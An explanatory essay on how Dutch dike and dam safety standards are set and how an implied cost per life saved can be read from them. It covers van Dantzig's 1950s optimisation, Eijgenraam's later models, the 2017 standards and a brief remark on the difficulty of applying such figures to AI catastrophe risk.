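# Design standards for rare catastrophes, and what they imply for spending on AI risk

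## How standards for very rare disasters work, and how a cost per life is read from them

Governments set safety standards for dikes, dams, buildings and nuclear plants, and some of these standards guard against events rarer than any in recorded memory. For example, dike section 8-1 in the Dutch province of Flevoland, a 25.5-kilometre embankment that protects the growing city of Almere, must be strong enough to keep the chance of a flood at or below 1 in 10,000 per year. This figure comes from IPLO's *Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving* (2024), a working text of the decree that now contains the Dutch flood limits. Staatsblad's *Wet van 2 november 2016 tot wijziging van de Waterwet* (2016), the act that introduced these limits, counts only dike failures that cause deaths or substantial economic damage as floods.

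Slootjes and Wagenaar (2016), in *Factsheets normering primaire waterkeringen*, estimated that a flood at this section of dike would affect 150,000 people, kill 410 and do €15 billion of damage, and that making the dike ten times safer would cost about €76 million. We can use figures like these to calculate how much money a safety rule commits for each life it is expected to save. It is harder to tell whether that amount shows what a society is willing to pay to prevent a disaster that kills many people at once, and whether the society would be equally willing to pay to prevent a catastrophe caused by AI.

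### What "one in ten thousand per year" means

A flood with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 is equally likely every year, including this one. Over an 80-year life, the chance of at least one such flood is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^80, or about 0.8%. Engineers often describe the flood as having a return period of 10,000 years, which is the average gap between such floods over a very long run. The chance of at least one in any 10,000 years is 63%, because some periods of that length will have two or three and others none.

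A country with many structures can also expect a failure somewhere even if each one meets a strict standard. The Netherlands has 237 primary dike sections, which hold back the sea, the large rivers and the large lakes, according to Staatscourant (2025), the Dutch government gazette. If each section had a 1 in 10,000 chance of flooding per year and they failed independently, the chance of a flood somewhere would be about 2.3% per year, and about 85% over an 80-year life. This is only an illustration, because the real limits differ from section to section and a single storm loads many dikes at once.

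The "1 in 10,000" in a standard comes from a model, because nobody has 10,000 years of measurements. *Fundamentals of Flood Protection* (2016), a Dutch handbook for dike professionals from the Expertise Network for Flood Protection, puts the usable record of water levels at perhaps a hundred years. Statisticians fit a curve to the yearly maxima in that record and extend it far past the last data point. The further they extend it, the more uncertain the estimate becomes.

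### The chance of the load and the chance of the failure

A phrase like "a one-in-ten-thousand-year dike" can refer to either of two probabilities. The annual exceedance probability is the chance that the load, such as the water level or the shaking of the ground, reaches or passes a given level at least once in a year. The failure probability is the yearly chance that the dike or dam itself gives way. The *Risk-Informed Decision Making Guidelines* (2016) from FERC, the American federal regulator of hydropower dams, connect the two through a fragility curve, which gives the chance of failure at each level of load.

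Suppose two dikes share a design water level of 5 metres, which the sea reaches with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000. It reaches 4 metres with a probability of 1 in 1,000, so a peak between 4 and 5 metres has a probability of 9 in 10,000. The first dike stands on firm clay. It fails in 1% of the floods between 4 and 5 metres and in 30% of those above 5 metres, and its failure probability is

0.0009 × 0.01 + 0.0001 × 0.30 = 0.000039, or about 1 in 26,000 per year.

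The other dike stands on sand, through which water can seep and carry soil away. It fails in 20% of the lesser floods and 90% of the greater ones, so its chance of failing is 0.00027 per year, or about 1 in 3,700. That is seven times the first dike's chance, though both meet the same design level.

Until 2017, Dutch standards specified a water level that dikes had to withstand safely. In the most populous west of the country, this level had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded. Since then, the standards have specified a probability of flooding instead. Treating these two probabilities as the same measure leads to errors when comparing the old and new rules, or a dike with a dam or a reactor. It also leads to errors in calculating lives saved, because people die when the structure fails, and the probability of exceeding its design load is a poor guide to how often that happens.

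### Risk to one person and risk to many at once

Individual risk is the yearly chance that the hazard kills a person at a given place. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter in a university textbook on risk, writes it as a product:

individual risk = probability of the accident × probability of death if the accident happens.

For the Flevoland dike, Slootjes and Wagenaar assumed that 44% of residents would leave before the water came. They estimated mortality among those who stayed in the most exposed neighbourhood at 2.9%, a figure that allows for floods reaching the same streets from other dike sections. At an annual flood probability of 1 in 10,000, a resident's individual risk is 0.0001 × 0.56 × 0.029, or about 1.6 in a million per year. Dutch law limits this risk to 1 in 100,000 per year for everyone behind a primary dike, which TU Delft estimates shortens an average life by about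 11 days. A dike here with an annual flood probability of 1 in 1,600 would meet that limit.

Individual risk doesn't depend on how many people share it. The same textbook imagines a car with a technical fault that kills one person per 100,000 cars each year. With 1,000 cars on the road, the fault causes one death a century. With 10 million, it causes 100 deaths a year, though no driver is in more danger. Those deaths happen one at a time, whereas societal risk, as regulators of dams and chemical plants use the term, concerns accidents that kill many people together. It is usually shown as an F-N curve, a graph of the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people.

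An invented dam with three possible accidents shows how the curve comes about.

| Accident | Deaths (N) | Yearly chance of this accident | Yearly chance of N or more deaths (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate failure | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 800 |
| Partial breach | 100 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Complete collapse | 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

The last column adds up the chances from the bottom, because a collapse that kills 1,000 is also an accident that kills at least 10. Plotting its values on logarithmic axes gives the F-N curve. Multiplying each accident's deaths by its own chance and adding the results gives 0.08 expected deaths per year, of which 0.05 come from the complete collapse, the rarest of the three accidents.

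A regulator can draw a limit line on the same graph and ask that the curve stay below it. The limit has the form F ≤ C / N^α, where C sets the line's height and α its slope. If α = 1, an accident with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer, while if α = 2, it must be a hundred times rarer, which gives extra weight to large accidents. The Dutch reference line for chemical plants and similar installations uses α = 2. It allows a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 per year for accidents with ten or more deaths, and at most 1 in 10 million per year for those with a hundred or more.

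### Three ways to write the rule

The oldest way to set such a standard is to choose a very severe event and require the structure to survive it. Dutch villages used to raise their levees to the highest water anyone had recorded. Designers of large dams go further and calculate the probable maximum flood, the largest flood they judge physically possible at the site. In what FERC calls the standards-based approach, engineers follow set rules for design events, strength and safety margins, and a structure that meets the rules is considered safe. Because this approach doesn't use probabilities, it gives no estimate of the remaining risk. FERC notes that this risk is rarely zero and disputes the view, held by many dam engineers, that it is negligible. It adds that the method is poorly suited to some causes of failure, including internal erosion, jammed spillway gates and operator mistakes.

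A regulator may instead set a maximum probability, either of failure or of death, and let engineers choose a design that meets it. If the limit on each resident's annual risk of dying in a flood is 1 in 100,000 and a flood would kill one resident in ten, the dike's annual probability of failure can be at most 1 in 10,000. If a flood would kill one in a hundred, it can be as high as 1 in 1,000. The calculation does not include cost, although those who chose the limit may well have considered it.

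The rule can also come from weighing the cost of protection against the expected loss. Each increase in strength costs money but lowers the expected yearly damage, and the best design is the point beyond which more protection would cost more than it saves. The commission that the Dutch government appointed after the 1953 flood, which killed 1,836 people, reasoned this way.

In practice, these methods are combined. The approach TU Delft describes for Dutch flood defences calculates one tolerable failure probability from individual risk, another from societal risk and a third from economics, then adopts the lowest. For the Flevoland dike, the lowest was the economic one. It was far below the 1 in 1,600 required by individual risk, mainly because so much property lies behind the dike.

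### Putting money on a small change in risk

A cost-benefit test that includes deaths needs to put a monetary value on them, usually the value of a statistical life (VSL). The VSL is based on what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, not on the worth of any particular person. Suppose that each of 100,000 people would pay €50 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay €5 million to prevent one death on average, so the VSL in that population is €5 million. Slootjes and Wagenaar used €6.7 million per death, which also covers five injured people for each person killed.

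Other regulators set a limit on risk first, then use cost to decide whether the owner of a hazard must reduce the risk further. The British ALARP principle requires the owner to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". In FERC's version for dams, an owner already under the limit must keep reducing the risk until further reduction is impracticable or not cost-effective. Some regulators give safety extra weight with a disproportion factor, which means the owner can refuse a measure only if it costs more than its benefit multiplied by that factor. With a VSL of €5 million and a factor of 3, an owner would have to accept measures costing up to €15 million per life saved.

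### Reading the cost per life from a rule

The same arithmetic can run backwards. Given what a rule costs and how much risk it removes, one can solve for the price per life at which the rule would just be worth having:

implied cost per life saved = (yearly cost − yearly property damage avoided) ÷ (reduction in yearly probability × deaths if the event happens).

A dike protects houses as well as people, so only the cost left after subtracting the avoided property damage is a price on lives. This subtraction is missing from some published figures. FERC's "cost to save a statistical life" divides the whole cost of a measure by the lives it saves, so it is higher for the same project.

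In an invented town, a flood would kill 500 people and destroy €2 billion of property. The town's embankment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year. Reducing that to 1 in 10,000 would cost €100 million, or €4 million a year at 4% interest. This would lower the yearly probability of failure by 0.0009, avoiding €1.8 million of expected damage and 0.45 expected deaths each year. The implied cost per life saved is therefore (4 − 1.8) ÷ 0.45, or €4.9 million.

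Suppose the town then moves to a standard of 1 in 100,000 for another €100 million. Assuming that each tenfold improvement costs the same is a fair first approximation for dikes, because each improvement takes roughly the same extra height.

| Step | Yearly cost | Damage avoided per year | Deaths avoided per year | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | €4 million | €1.8 million | 0.45 | €4.9 million |
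| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | €4 million | €0.18 million | 0.045 | €85 million |
| Both steps together | €8 million | €1.98 million | 0.495 | €12 million |

The second step costs as much as the first and removes a tenth as much risk. Its €85 million per life is the marginal cost, which is what the town pays for the last lives saved. The €12 million for the whole programme is an average, pulled down by the cheap first step. A report that the town "spends €12 million per life" would be accurate, but it would leave out that the town had just agreed to pay seven times as much for the last lives saved. The marginal cost is the relevant figure for willingness to pay. It sets a lower limit when a town accepts a step and an upper limit when it refuses one. A town that took the first step and knowingly refused the second has shown that it values a life saved at between €4.9 million and €85 million.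 Rules that move in tenfold jumps will often leave a range this wide.

The Flevoland figures are harder to interpret because the implied cost per life depends heavily on the estimate of property damage. If, for illustration, any tenfold reduction in the chance of flooding there costs €76 million, and money again costs 4%, each reduction costs about €3 million a year. Going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 avoids €13.5 million of expected damage a year. That is more than four times the annual cost, so the implied cost per life is negative, and we can't infer from the decision what value anyone put on the 410 deaths. A further step to 1 in 100,000 would cost about €46 million per life at the 2011 damage estimate. With the €31 billion of damage that Slootjes and Wagenaar projected for 2050 and the same number of deaths, the same step on the same dike would cost about €7 million per life.

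### From an implied cost to a willingness to pay

Economists call a valuation a revealed preference when they infer it from what people or governments do. According to TU Delft, the Dutch advisory committee on water defences used this idea when it assumed that accident statistics reflect what society accepts and derived its proposed limits from them. But the Expertise Network for Flood Protection holds that no calculation can settle how safe is safe enough, and that society and politics must decide.

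When officials set a standard by cost-benefit analysis that values each death at €6.7 million, the marginal cost per life saved will come out near €6.7 million because they assumed that figure. A rule that fixes a probability or names a largest possible flood avoids this circularity, but the officials who wrote it may never have worked out what it would cost. Inferring what a government will pay to save a life is most reliable where the government knew the price of additional protection, was free to decline it, and paid.

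Any such figure is harder to apply to AI. The formula requires the yearly probability of the event, how much a safety measure lowers that probability, and the number of deaths. Dike engineers estimate the first two from a century of water levels and from tests of soil and structures. There is no comparable record for an AI catastrophe, and the number of deaths could run from thousands to the whole human population, which is far beyond the range for which any government has written and funded a dike or dam standard.

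## Choosing a dike height by weighing cost against expected loss

The 1-in-10,000 water level that Dutch standards used for the west of the country until 2017 goes back to a storm surge on 1 February 1953, which broke the dikes of the southwestern Netherlands in 67 places and flooded more than 150,000 hectares. Over 1,800 people died, and the economic loss was between 1.5 and 2 billion guilders. Within three weeks the government appointed the Delta Committee to plan new defences. In October 1953 J. Th. Thijsse, director of the hydraulic laboratory at Delft, asked the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam, which was advising the committee, how high the dikes should be, given what they cost, what a flood destroys and how often the sea reaches each height. The mathematician David van Dantzig gave an answer in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956) that Dutch cost-benefit studies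 still used half a century later.

### From sea levels to a dike height

In 1939 the engineer P. J. Wemelsfelder undermined the old practice of building dikes to the highest water on record. He plotted fifty years of high tides at Hook of Holland, the sea entrance to Rotterdam, on logarithmic paper. The frequencies fell along a straight line, with no sign of a highest possible level. Every dike therefore leaves some chance of a flood, so choosing its height means deciding how small a chance is worth paying for.

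Van Dantzig began with this line, which stands for an exponential curve. Let p0 be the yearly probability that the sea exceeds the level at which the present dike breaks. Raising the dike by X metres lowers that probability to

p(X) = p0 · e^(−αX).

The constant α measures how quickly the chance of high water falls as the water level considered rises. At van Dantzig's cautious value of 2.6 per metre, raising the dike by 27 cm halves the chance of a flood, and raising it by 89 cm divides the chance by ten.

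Heightening has a fixed cost I0, whatever the height, and a further cost of k guilders per metre:

I(X) = I0 + kX.

A higher dike needs a broader base, so each extra metre costs more than the last, but van Dantzig found that the cost per extra metre was nearly constant over the range of heights that mattered for central Holland.

For the damage he assumed all or nothing. While the sea stays below the critical level there is no loss, and once it rises above that level the flood destroys everything of value behind the dike, worth V in total. The expected loss is then p(X) · V per year. To compare a yearly loss with a one-off building cost, he imagined an insurance fund just large enough for its interest to cover the expected loss for ever. At an interest rate of δ per cent, the fund must hold

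L(X) = 100 · p0 · V · e^(−αX) / δ.

The total cost, I + L, is smallest where one more centimetre of dike costs exactly as much as it takes off the fund. At that point the derivative of the total is zero:

k − 100 · p0 · V · α · e^(−αX) / δ = 0.

Solving for X gives

X = (1/α) · ln(100 · p0 · V · α / (δ · k)).

The fixed cost has dropped out because it affects only whether to build, not how high. TU Delft's *Optimization Example* adds a separate check that the whole investment costs less than the risk it removes. TU Delft's *Economic Optimization* suggests the same calculation for sprinklers and ventilation in tunnels.

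Van Dantzig knew several of the constants only roughly, so he took each one from the cautious end of what experts thought realistic. The existing dikes had a critical level of 4.25 m above mean sea level, which he assumed the sea would exceed with a probability of 0.0038 per year, or 1 in 263. He put V at 10 billion guilders, k at 42 million guilders per metre and δ at 2. This last figure is a reduced interest rate, 4% interest less the 2% a year by which the wealth behind the dike grows. With these values,

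X = ln(100 × 0.0038 × 10^10 × 2.6 / (2 × 42,000,000)) / 2.6 = ln(117.6) / 2.6 = 1.83 m,

which brings the critical level to about 6.1 m.

### The optimal probability

Two years earlier, van Dantzig (1954) had explained the formula more simply in *Economic decision problems for flood prevention*. Raising the dike by 1/α, or 38.5 cm, divides the flood probability by e, about 2.7. This costs k/α, or 16.2 million guilders, on which the yearly interest at 2% is 323,000 guilders. The expected loss with the old dike is 0.0038 × 10 billion, or 38 million guilders a year, which is 118 times that interest. The natural logarithm of 118 is 4.77, so the dike should be raised by 4.77 steps of 38.5 cm.

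Putting the best X back into the exceedance curve gives the optimal flood probability:

P* = interest rate × cost of cutting the risk by a factor e / loss in a flood.

Here P* is 0.02 × 16.2 million / 10 billion, or about 1 in 31,000 per year. The formula doesn't include the old probability p0, so a neglected dike and a good one should end up equally safe, though the neglected one needs more work.

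Doubling the loss from a flood halves the optimal flood probability, to 1 in 62,000. Reaching that stricter standard adds only ln(2)/α, or 27 cm, to the dike's height and costs about 11 million guilders. Large disagreements about how much a flood would destroy therefore lead to only small disagreements about how high the dike should be.

The simple formula leaves out that the Netherlands is sinking while the sea rises. Van Dantzig estimated that dikes lose about 0.7 m of height per century relative to the sea, and used 1 m to be cautious. At 1 m per century, the flood probability grows by 2.6% a year, on top of the 2% growth in wealth. Expected losses therefore grow faster than the 4% interest on the fund, and without further heightening no fund could cover them indefinitely. So in his full model, the Dutch restore the lost height every 75 years. Allowing for sinking adds a little over a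 third of a metre to the first heightening. He also doubled V to allow for deaths and other losses without a market price.

| Calculation | Heightening | Critical sea level | Yearly flood probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | 1.83 m | 6.08 m | 1 in 31,000 |
| Simple formula, V doubled | 2.10 m | 6.35 m | 1 in 62,000 |
| Full model, V doubled | 2.48 m | 6.73 m | 1 in 166,000 |
| Van Dantzig's own judgement | 1.75 m | 6.00 m | 1 in 25,000 |

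Van Dantzig thought it too pessimistic to assume the worst about every constant at once. He tried several combinations of values that were more reasonable and arrived at about 6.00 m, which he considered safe enough.

### A factor of two for lives

The model accounts for deaths only by doubling the material losses, V. Van Dantzig did not claim to have derived this factor, and wrote that he chose it "just to try a figure". He had considered basing a norm on what the state already spent on saving lives elsewhere, but decided against it because those amounts varied too much.

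He wrote that for the 1953 flood this would amount to about 100,000 guilders per death. That figure appears to be too low by a factor of about ten, since dividing his own estimate of 1.5 to 2 billion guilders by 1,800 deaths gives between 830,000 and 1.1 million. Judging by the practice of life insurance, Van Dantzig thought even 100,000 guilders was far more than anyone would accept as a general norm. But he also saw that an acceptable sum would hardly change the dikes. At 100,000 guilders each, the 1,800 deaths would add about a tenth to the material loss, which would justify raising the dikes by about 4 cm. He considered so small an increase technically impossible and emotionally unacceptable.

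The factor of two had to cover loss of life, cultural goods, disease, the disorganisation that follows a flood, and what van Dantzig called the value of control. By this he meant that people would rather spend a million guilders on dikes than lose a million in a flood, and would probably spend several times as much. He added that no mathematical or economic argument could determine the factor, and that the responsible authorities had to choose it.

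Van Dantzig also had doubts about using expected loss at all. Averages make sense for an insurer with thousands of similar policies, but a country faces few risks as large as the flooding of Holland, and many good outcomes do not cancel one bad one. He kept expected loss mainly because it simplified the analysis.

### How the optimum became 1 in 10,000

The Delta Committee (1962) arrived at a lower dike by a different method. It started from the 1953 surge, which had reached 3.85 m at Hook of Holland, and considered how much worse the storm could have been. *The development of the Dutch Flood safety strategy* (Voorendt, 2015) lists the possible increases. A higher astronomical tide could have added 44 cm, a worse storm track 30 cm, wind peaking at high tide 21 cm, and resonance in the sea basin 20 cm. Adding the total of 1.15 m to the 1953 level gives 5.00 m.

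The committee therefore chose the 5 m level before estimating its probability. It then extended the frequency curve to 5 m and found a yearly chance of about 1 in 10,000, or 1% per century. The Mathematical Centre called this height "not entirely unacceptable" for that probability, although on the low side. No one knew how far the curve could reliably be extended. With van Dantzig's cautious constants, the yearly chance of the sea passing 5 m is about 1 in 1,850. Later measurements support the committee's estimate. Voorendt cites a 2014 analysis by Henk Jan Verhagen of Delft, which used 150 years of data and put the 1-in-10,000 level at 4.84 m.

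The economic calculation served as a cross-check. TU Delft lists the inputs for the low-lying west of the country: a loss of 24.2 billion guilders, a reduced interest rate of 1.5%, a cost of 40.1 million guilders per metre, and 33 cm of height for each factor e. The optimal probability is then

P* = 0.015 × (40.1 million × 0.33) / 24.2 billion = 0.0000082,

or about 1 in 122,000. Rounded to 8 in a million, it becomes the 1 in 125,000 that appears in accounts of the committee's work. The matching sea level is 5.83 m, and van Dantzig's report to the committee gave 6 m.

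The committee still kept 5 m. It argued that a sea slightly above the design level would not immediately break a dike, so Van Dantzig's 6 m was a "disaster level" and the design level could be lower. The economist Carel Eijgenraam (2006) reports in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* that the committee guessed floods to be 12.5 times rarer than seas above the design level. Since 12.5 × 10,000 is 125,000, this guess accounts for the difference between the two probabilities. The exact match suggests that the committee may have derived the factor from those probabilities rather than from knowledge of how dikes fail.

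The committee had thought a dike was less likely to fail than the water was to reach its design level, but later studies found that the reverse was often true. According to TU Delft, river dikes designed for a 1-in-1,250 water level often had a failure probability of around 1 in 100, because the soil in or under a dike can give way long before the water reaches the top.

The committee also rejected the factor of two. According to Voorendt, its members reasoned that van Dantzig had already overstated the damage by assuming the total loss of everything behind the dike. This complicates any attempt to infer a value of life from the Dutch standard. If a 1-in-10,000 design level had really meant a 1-in-125,000 chance of flooding, the last centimetres of dike would have paid for themselves in property alone, and the implied cost per life saved would have been zero at the margin. Any allowance for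 lives would have been included in the overstated damage. If floods had instead been as likely as the design level itself, the dikes would have been too low even on property grounds. Another 33 cm would have cost about 200,000 guilders a year in interest and avoided about 1.5 million guilders of expected damage.

The committee did explicitly weigh whether the country could afford the works. It expected them to cost 2.0 to 2.2 billion guilders over 20 to 25 years. Voorendt puts this at about 0.5% of national expenditure in 1955, which the committee considered acceptable. It also allowed weaker protection where less was at stake. For the southwest, where each dike protected a smaller area, it accepted about 1 in 4,000, which lowered the design level by about 30 cm.

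Van Dantzig told the committee that it would one day regret setting so low a standard. In *How High is High Enough?*, the historians Kruizinga and Lewis (2018) argue that the committee's members presented compromises as scientific certainty, and that parliament accepted them without serious questioning. The final report is franker than this suggests, warning that the design levels conceal a great deal of uncertainty and that the economic results vary greatly with what it calls guesses. But the Dutch edition appeared in 1960, two years after parliament passed the act authorising the works.

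### Why the probability should keep falling

Van Dantzig's formula is flawed because it accounts for economic growth, through a reduced interest rate, only when setting the first heightening. Each later round of works in his plan merely restores the height lost to sinking, so the flood probability returns to the same value every time. By then a flood would cause far greater losses, and since the optimal probability is inversely proportional to the loss, it should have fallen. Eijgenraam pointed out that a planner who applied the formula again after 75 years would choose a higher dike than van Dantzig had originally planned.

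Eijgenraam's remedy was to track the expected yearly loss, S, which is the flood probability times the damage. Between heightenings, S grows at a rate β, the sum of the growth rates of wealth and flood probability. Raising the dike by u divides S by e^(αu). If heightening had no fixed cost, the cheapest plan would be to raise the dike continuously by small amounts. Because each heightening does have a fixed cost, it is better to wait until S reaches an upper limit, raise the dike enough to bring S down to a lower limit, and then repeat the cycle.

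Two conditions set the constant limits between which the expected yearly loss moves. First, the works should begin when they would reduce that loss by as much as a year's interest on their full cost, including the fixed part. Second, the last centimetre of added height must be worth its cost, counting both the immediate reduction in risk and the longer wait until the next round of works. Over time, the expected loss follows a saw-tooth between the two limits. The flood probability also follows a saw-tooth, but it trends downwards as wealth grows.

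Eijgenraam reworked van Dantzig's cautious case for central Holland, with the damage doubled and a fixed cost of 61.7 million guilders that he derived from the committee's report. His first heightening was 2.36 m, close to the 2.44 m he got when he recalculated with the old formula. The later heightenings differed more, at 129 cm every 73 years instead of the 75 cm every 75 years in van Dantzig's plan.

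Each of these later rounds costs about 116 million guilders, or 4.6 million a year at 4% interest. It lowers the expected loss from about 4.8 million guilders a year to 0.17 million, a drop that matches the interest, as the timing condition requires. In 1953, those two levels of expected loss corresponded to annual flood probabilities of 1 in 4,150 and 1 in 120,000. After 73 years of 2% growth, the property is worth 4.3 times as much, so the same expected losses correspond to about 1 in 18,000 and 1 in 500,000.

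In the half-century after the flood, the Dutch economy grew by about 3.8% a year, almost twice as fast as van Dantzig had assumed, while the relative sea level at Hook of Holland rose at only 22 cm per century. These two errors nearly cancelled, so expected loss grew by 4.4% a year, against 4.6% in his cautious case. His formula would not have worked with these figures, though, because growth of 3.8% and interest of 4% leave a reduced rate of only 0.2%, and the recommended height rises steeply as that rate approaches zero.

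Eijgenraam concluded that the 1-in-10,000 standard for central Holland was very low, but his own results suggest that it was not far off at the start. The central value he calculated within the optimal band was about 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 16,000 for 1953. The standard became outdated because it stayed fixed while wealth grew. With wealth growing at 3.8% a year, keeping the expected loss constant would require a flood probability of nearly 1 in 100,000 fifty years later.

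Along the rivers, a uniform standard left about as many areas with too much protection as with too little. The law set 1 in 1,250 or 1 in 2,000 for the areas Eijgenraam studied, while his central estimates of the best standard for 2015 ranged from 1 in 50 for a thinly populated marsh to about 1 in 30,000 for the Gelderse Vallei, where a short dike protects a city.

The Alblasserwaard near Rotterdam, one of these areas, shows that the heights depend little on what planners assume about deaths. Eijgenraam's damage estimate of €22.7 billion excluded the value of lives, and the model gave a first heightening of 61 cm. Raising the damage by half, as including lives might, added 6 cm. If the country built for the middle climate scenario and the mild one came true, total costs would be only 6% higher than with perfect foresight. Eijgenraam expected building too little to cost more, and recommended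 acting earlier than the calculation indicates.

The interest rate has a much stronger effect on the probability. It multiplies everything else in the formula for P*, and in Eijgenraam's model the optimal probability is still almost proportional to it. In his example, an area's optimum is 1 in 3,500 at a rate of 4%. At 7% it would be 1 in 2,000 if nothing else changed.

### Proving the periodic plan, and turning it into law

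A plan that meets the two conditions may not have the lowest total cost. That cost depends on an endless series of dates and heights, and the problem is nonconvex, so a plan that no small change can improve may still be worse than a quite different one. *Optimal Strategies for Flood Prevention* (2017), published in *Management Science*, gave an explicit formula for the best plan overall. In its mathematical appendix, headed *Flood Prevention by Optimal Dike Heightening*, Eijgenraam, Brekelmans and colleagues showed that infinitely many series of heightenings satisfy the conditions for a minimum. They proved that the only series that repeats the same heightening each time has the lowest total cost.

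The proof also covers dikes in poor condition. If a dike's expected loss is still within the band, its owner should wait to raise the dike until the loss reaches the upper limit. If the loss is already above that limit, the owner should raise the dike at once, by enough to bring the loss back into the band, and then follow the regular cycle.

These results treat future growth in wealth and sea-level rise as known. Prins, van der Ploeg and van den Bremer (2025), in *Optimal Flood Protection in an Uncertain World*, dropped that assumption and applied their model to the Netherlands. They found that uncertainty about sea-level rise and flood damage always justifies more protection, although uncertainty about sea-level rise matters little for the first few decades. Uncertainty about economic growth can justify either more or less protection, depending on how willing people are to shift consumption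 over time.

A legal standard is harder to write in terms of expected loss, because inspectors need a fixed probability to test a dike against. Eijgenraam (2008), in *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas*, worked on converting expected loss into such a probability. In the earlier paper he had favoured the central value of the band, because when a dike falls below it, about twenty years still remain to plan and build. The 2017 paper derives a standard of this kind from the optimal plan. A national cost-benefit study applied the approach to every protected area in the country, and the government accepted the resulting standards as part of its Delta Programme for 2015.

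## The Dutch flood standards of 2017 and the cost of meeting them

The economic optimum that Eijgenraam refined is one of three tests behind the standards that took effect on 1 January 2017. Deltares' *Veranderingen in inzichten en gegevens gerelateerd aan de normering* (2024), an evaluation by a Dutch research institute for water and soil, lists the other two as individual risk and societal risk. For most dike sections, the government wrote the strictest of the three results into law.

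### Three tests for each section of dike

The individual-risk test applies the limit of 1 in 100,000 per year from the opening words of the 2016 act, which Staatsblad published. The highest flood probability that satisfies it is

1/100,000 ÷ (mortality among those who stay × share of residents who stay).

Evacuation therefore matters as much as the depth of the water. In a small, deep polder where a flood would kill a tenth of those who stayed, the Expertise Network for Flood Protection calculates a limit of 1 in 10,000 if nobody leaves in time and 1 in 1,000 if nine in ten do. The most dangerous neighbourhood sets the requirement for the whole section of dike, even if it is 40 km long.

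For the economic test, analysts estimated the optimal flood probability in 2050, the year by which all dikes must comply. They assumed economic growth of 1.9% a year and a discount rate of 5.5%, and counted €6.7 million for each death and €12,500 for each person whose home floods.

The third test gives extra protection to places where very many people could die. The ministry's background report, *Achtergronden bij de normering van de primaire waterkeringen in Nederland* (Slootjes and van der Most, 2016), explains how officials applied it. They drew an F-N curve for the whole country and compared it with a guideline from an earlier advisory committee. With the existing defences, the curve was far above the guideline, but meeting the first two tests would bring it below, so the guideline required nothing more. Officials still chose six "hot spots" around Rotterdam and Dordrecht, where the standards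 were lenient given the number of people who might die, and made the standard for each about three times stricter.

The standards also took account of vital infrastructure whose loss would affect the whole country. Only the gas installations in Groningen and the nuclear power plant at Borssele qualified. The calculation for the Groningen dike included the gas as extra damage and gave an economic optimum of 1 in 9,200. Slootjes and Wagenaar's ordinary damage and cost figures for that dike would give roughly 1 in 3,500 on their own.

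Most sections have two legal figures, a lower limit and an alert value. The lower limit is the highest flood probability the law allows. The alert value is stricter, and a dike that no longer meets it qualifies for a subsidy, so that its manager can plan works before the dike reaches the lower limit. Under the individual-risk test, the alert value corresponds to a risk of 1 in 200,000. Under the economic test, it is the middle of Eijgenraam's saw-tooth band, and the lower limit allows three times that flood probability. Officials then rounded each result to a class, such as 1 in 1,000, 1 in 3,000 or 1 in 10,000.

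The resulting lower limits range from 1 in 100 per year to 1 in 1,000,000 per year for the dike that protects Borssele. Economic efficiency accounts for most of the strict standards along the large rivers, on the coast of South Holland and in Flevoland. Individual risk usually determines the standard in the southwestern delta, and around Rotterdam the two tests often give similar results. According to the Expertise Network, individual risk determines the standard for about a third of the sections nationwide.

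A few standards do not follow from any of the tests. For the dunes of Terschelling, an island off the north coast, the law set a lower limit of 1 in 3,000. New flood simulations in 2015 showed that a breach there would cause almost no damage, but regional administrators had negotiated on the basis of the older figure, so it stayed. The dunes were already safer than 1 in 10,000, so this strict-looking standard cost nothing to meet and is not evidence of what anyone would pay for safety.

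### The cost-benefit study behind the economic test

The older standards had a weak economic basis outside central Holland. The first Delta Committee set standards for other coastal areas by comparing the possible damage, without considering what the dikes would cost. For the rivers, a committee in 1993 considered only standards of 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,250, because earlier dike works had spoiled the landscape. In 2008 a second Delta Committee, also without a cost-benefit analysis, recommended making every standard at least ten times stricter because population and wealth had grown since the 1960s.

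In *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands*, Kind estimated efficient standards for the whole country. He used a version of Eijgenraam's model that can handle several stretches of dike around one area, and more than 600 simulated floods. He valued lives, injuries and evacuations using choice experiments, in which many households answered questions about what they would pay for lower flood risk. These gave a value of a statistical life (VSL) of about €7 million, along with €100,000 for a serious injury and €2,500 for the stress and inconvenience of an evacuation. Deaths, injuries and other intangible harm made up about 30% of total damage on average.

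Kind also added 8% to material damage because households would pay more than their expected loss to avoid ruin. This risk premium comes from a short calculation. He assumed that a flood costs a household half its consumption and that the government repays 75% of the loss, leaving the household to bear 12.5%. With the degree of risk aversion he chose, avoiding a small chance of losing a share x of consumption is worth that chance multiplied by

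((1 − x)^−3 − 1) / 3.

For x = 0.125 this comes to 0.164. Adding the 0.375 that the government bears gives 0.539, a premium of 8% over the actual loss of 0.5. With the same formula, the premium would be 41% if the government repaid half the loss and 367% if it repaid nothing. Dutch law doesn't oblige the government to repay any fixed share, and Kind based the 75% on smaller disasters. The premium covers only financial loss and gives no extra weight to many deaths in one event.

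Kind illustrated his results with three areas. Area 14-3 lies near Rotterdam, area 43 is the Betuwe, a large region between two branches of the Rhine, and area 50 is the small city of Zutphen. The last column applies a rule of thumb that he fitted to all the areas:

optimal return period ≈ 38 × damage in a flood / cost of a tenfold cut in flood probability.

| Area | Damage in 2050 | Cost of a tenfold cut | Damage ÷ cost | Optimum from the model | Optimum from the rule |
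|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-3, near Rotterdam | €75.1 billion | €348 million | 216 | 1 in 13,700 | 1 in 8,200 |
| 43, Betuwe | €70.8 billion | €850 million | 83 | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 3,200 |
| 50, Zutphen | €6.6 billion | €35 million | 189 | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 7,200 |

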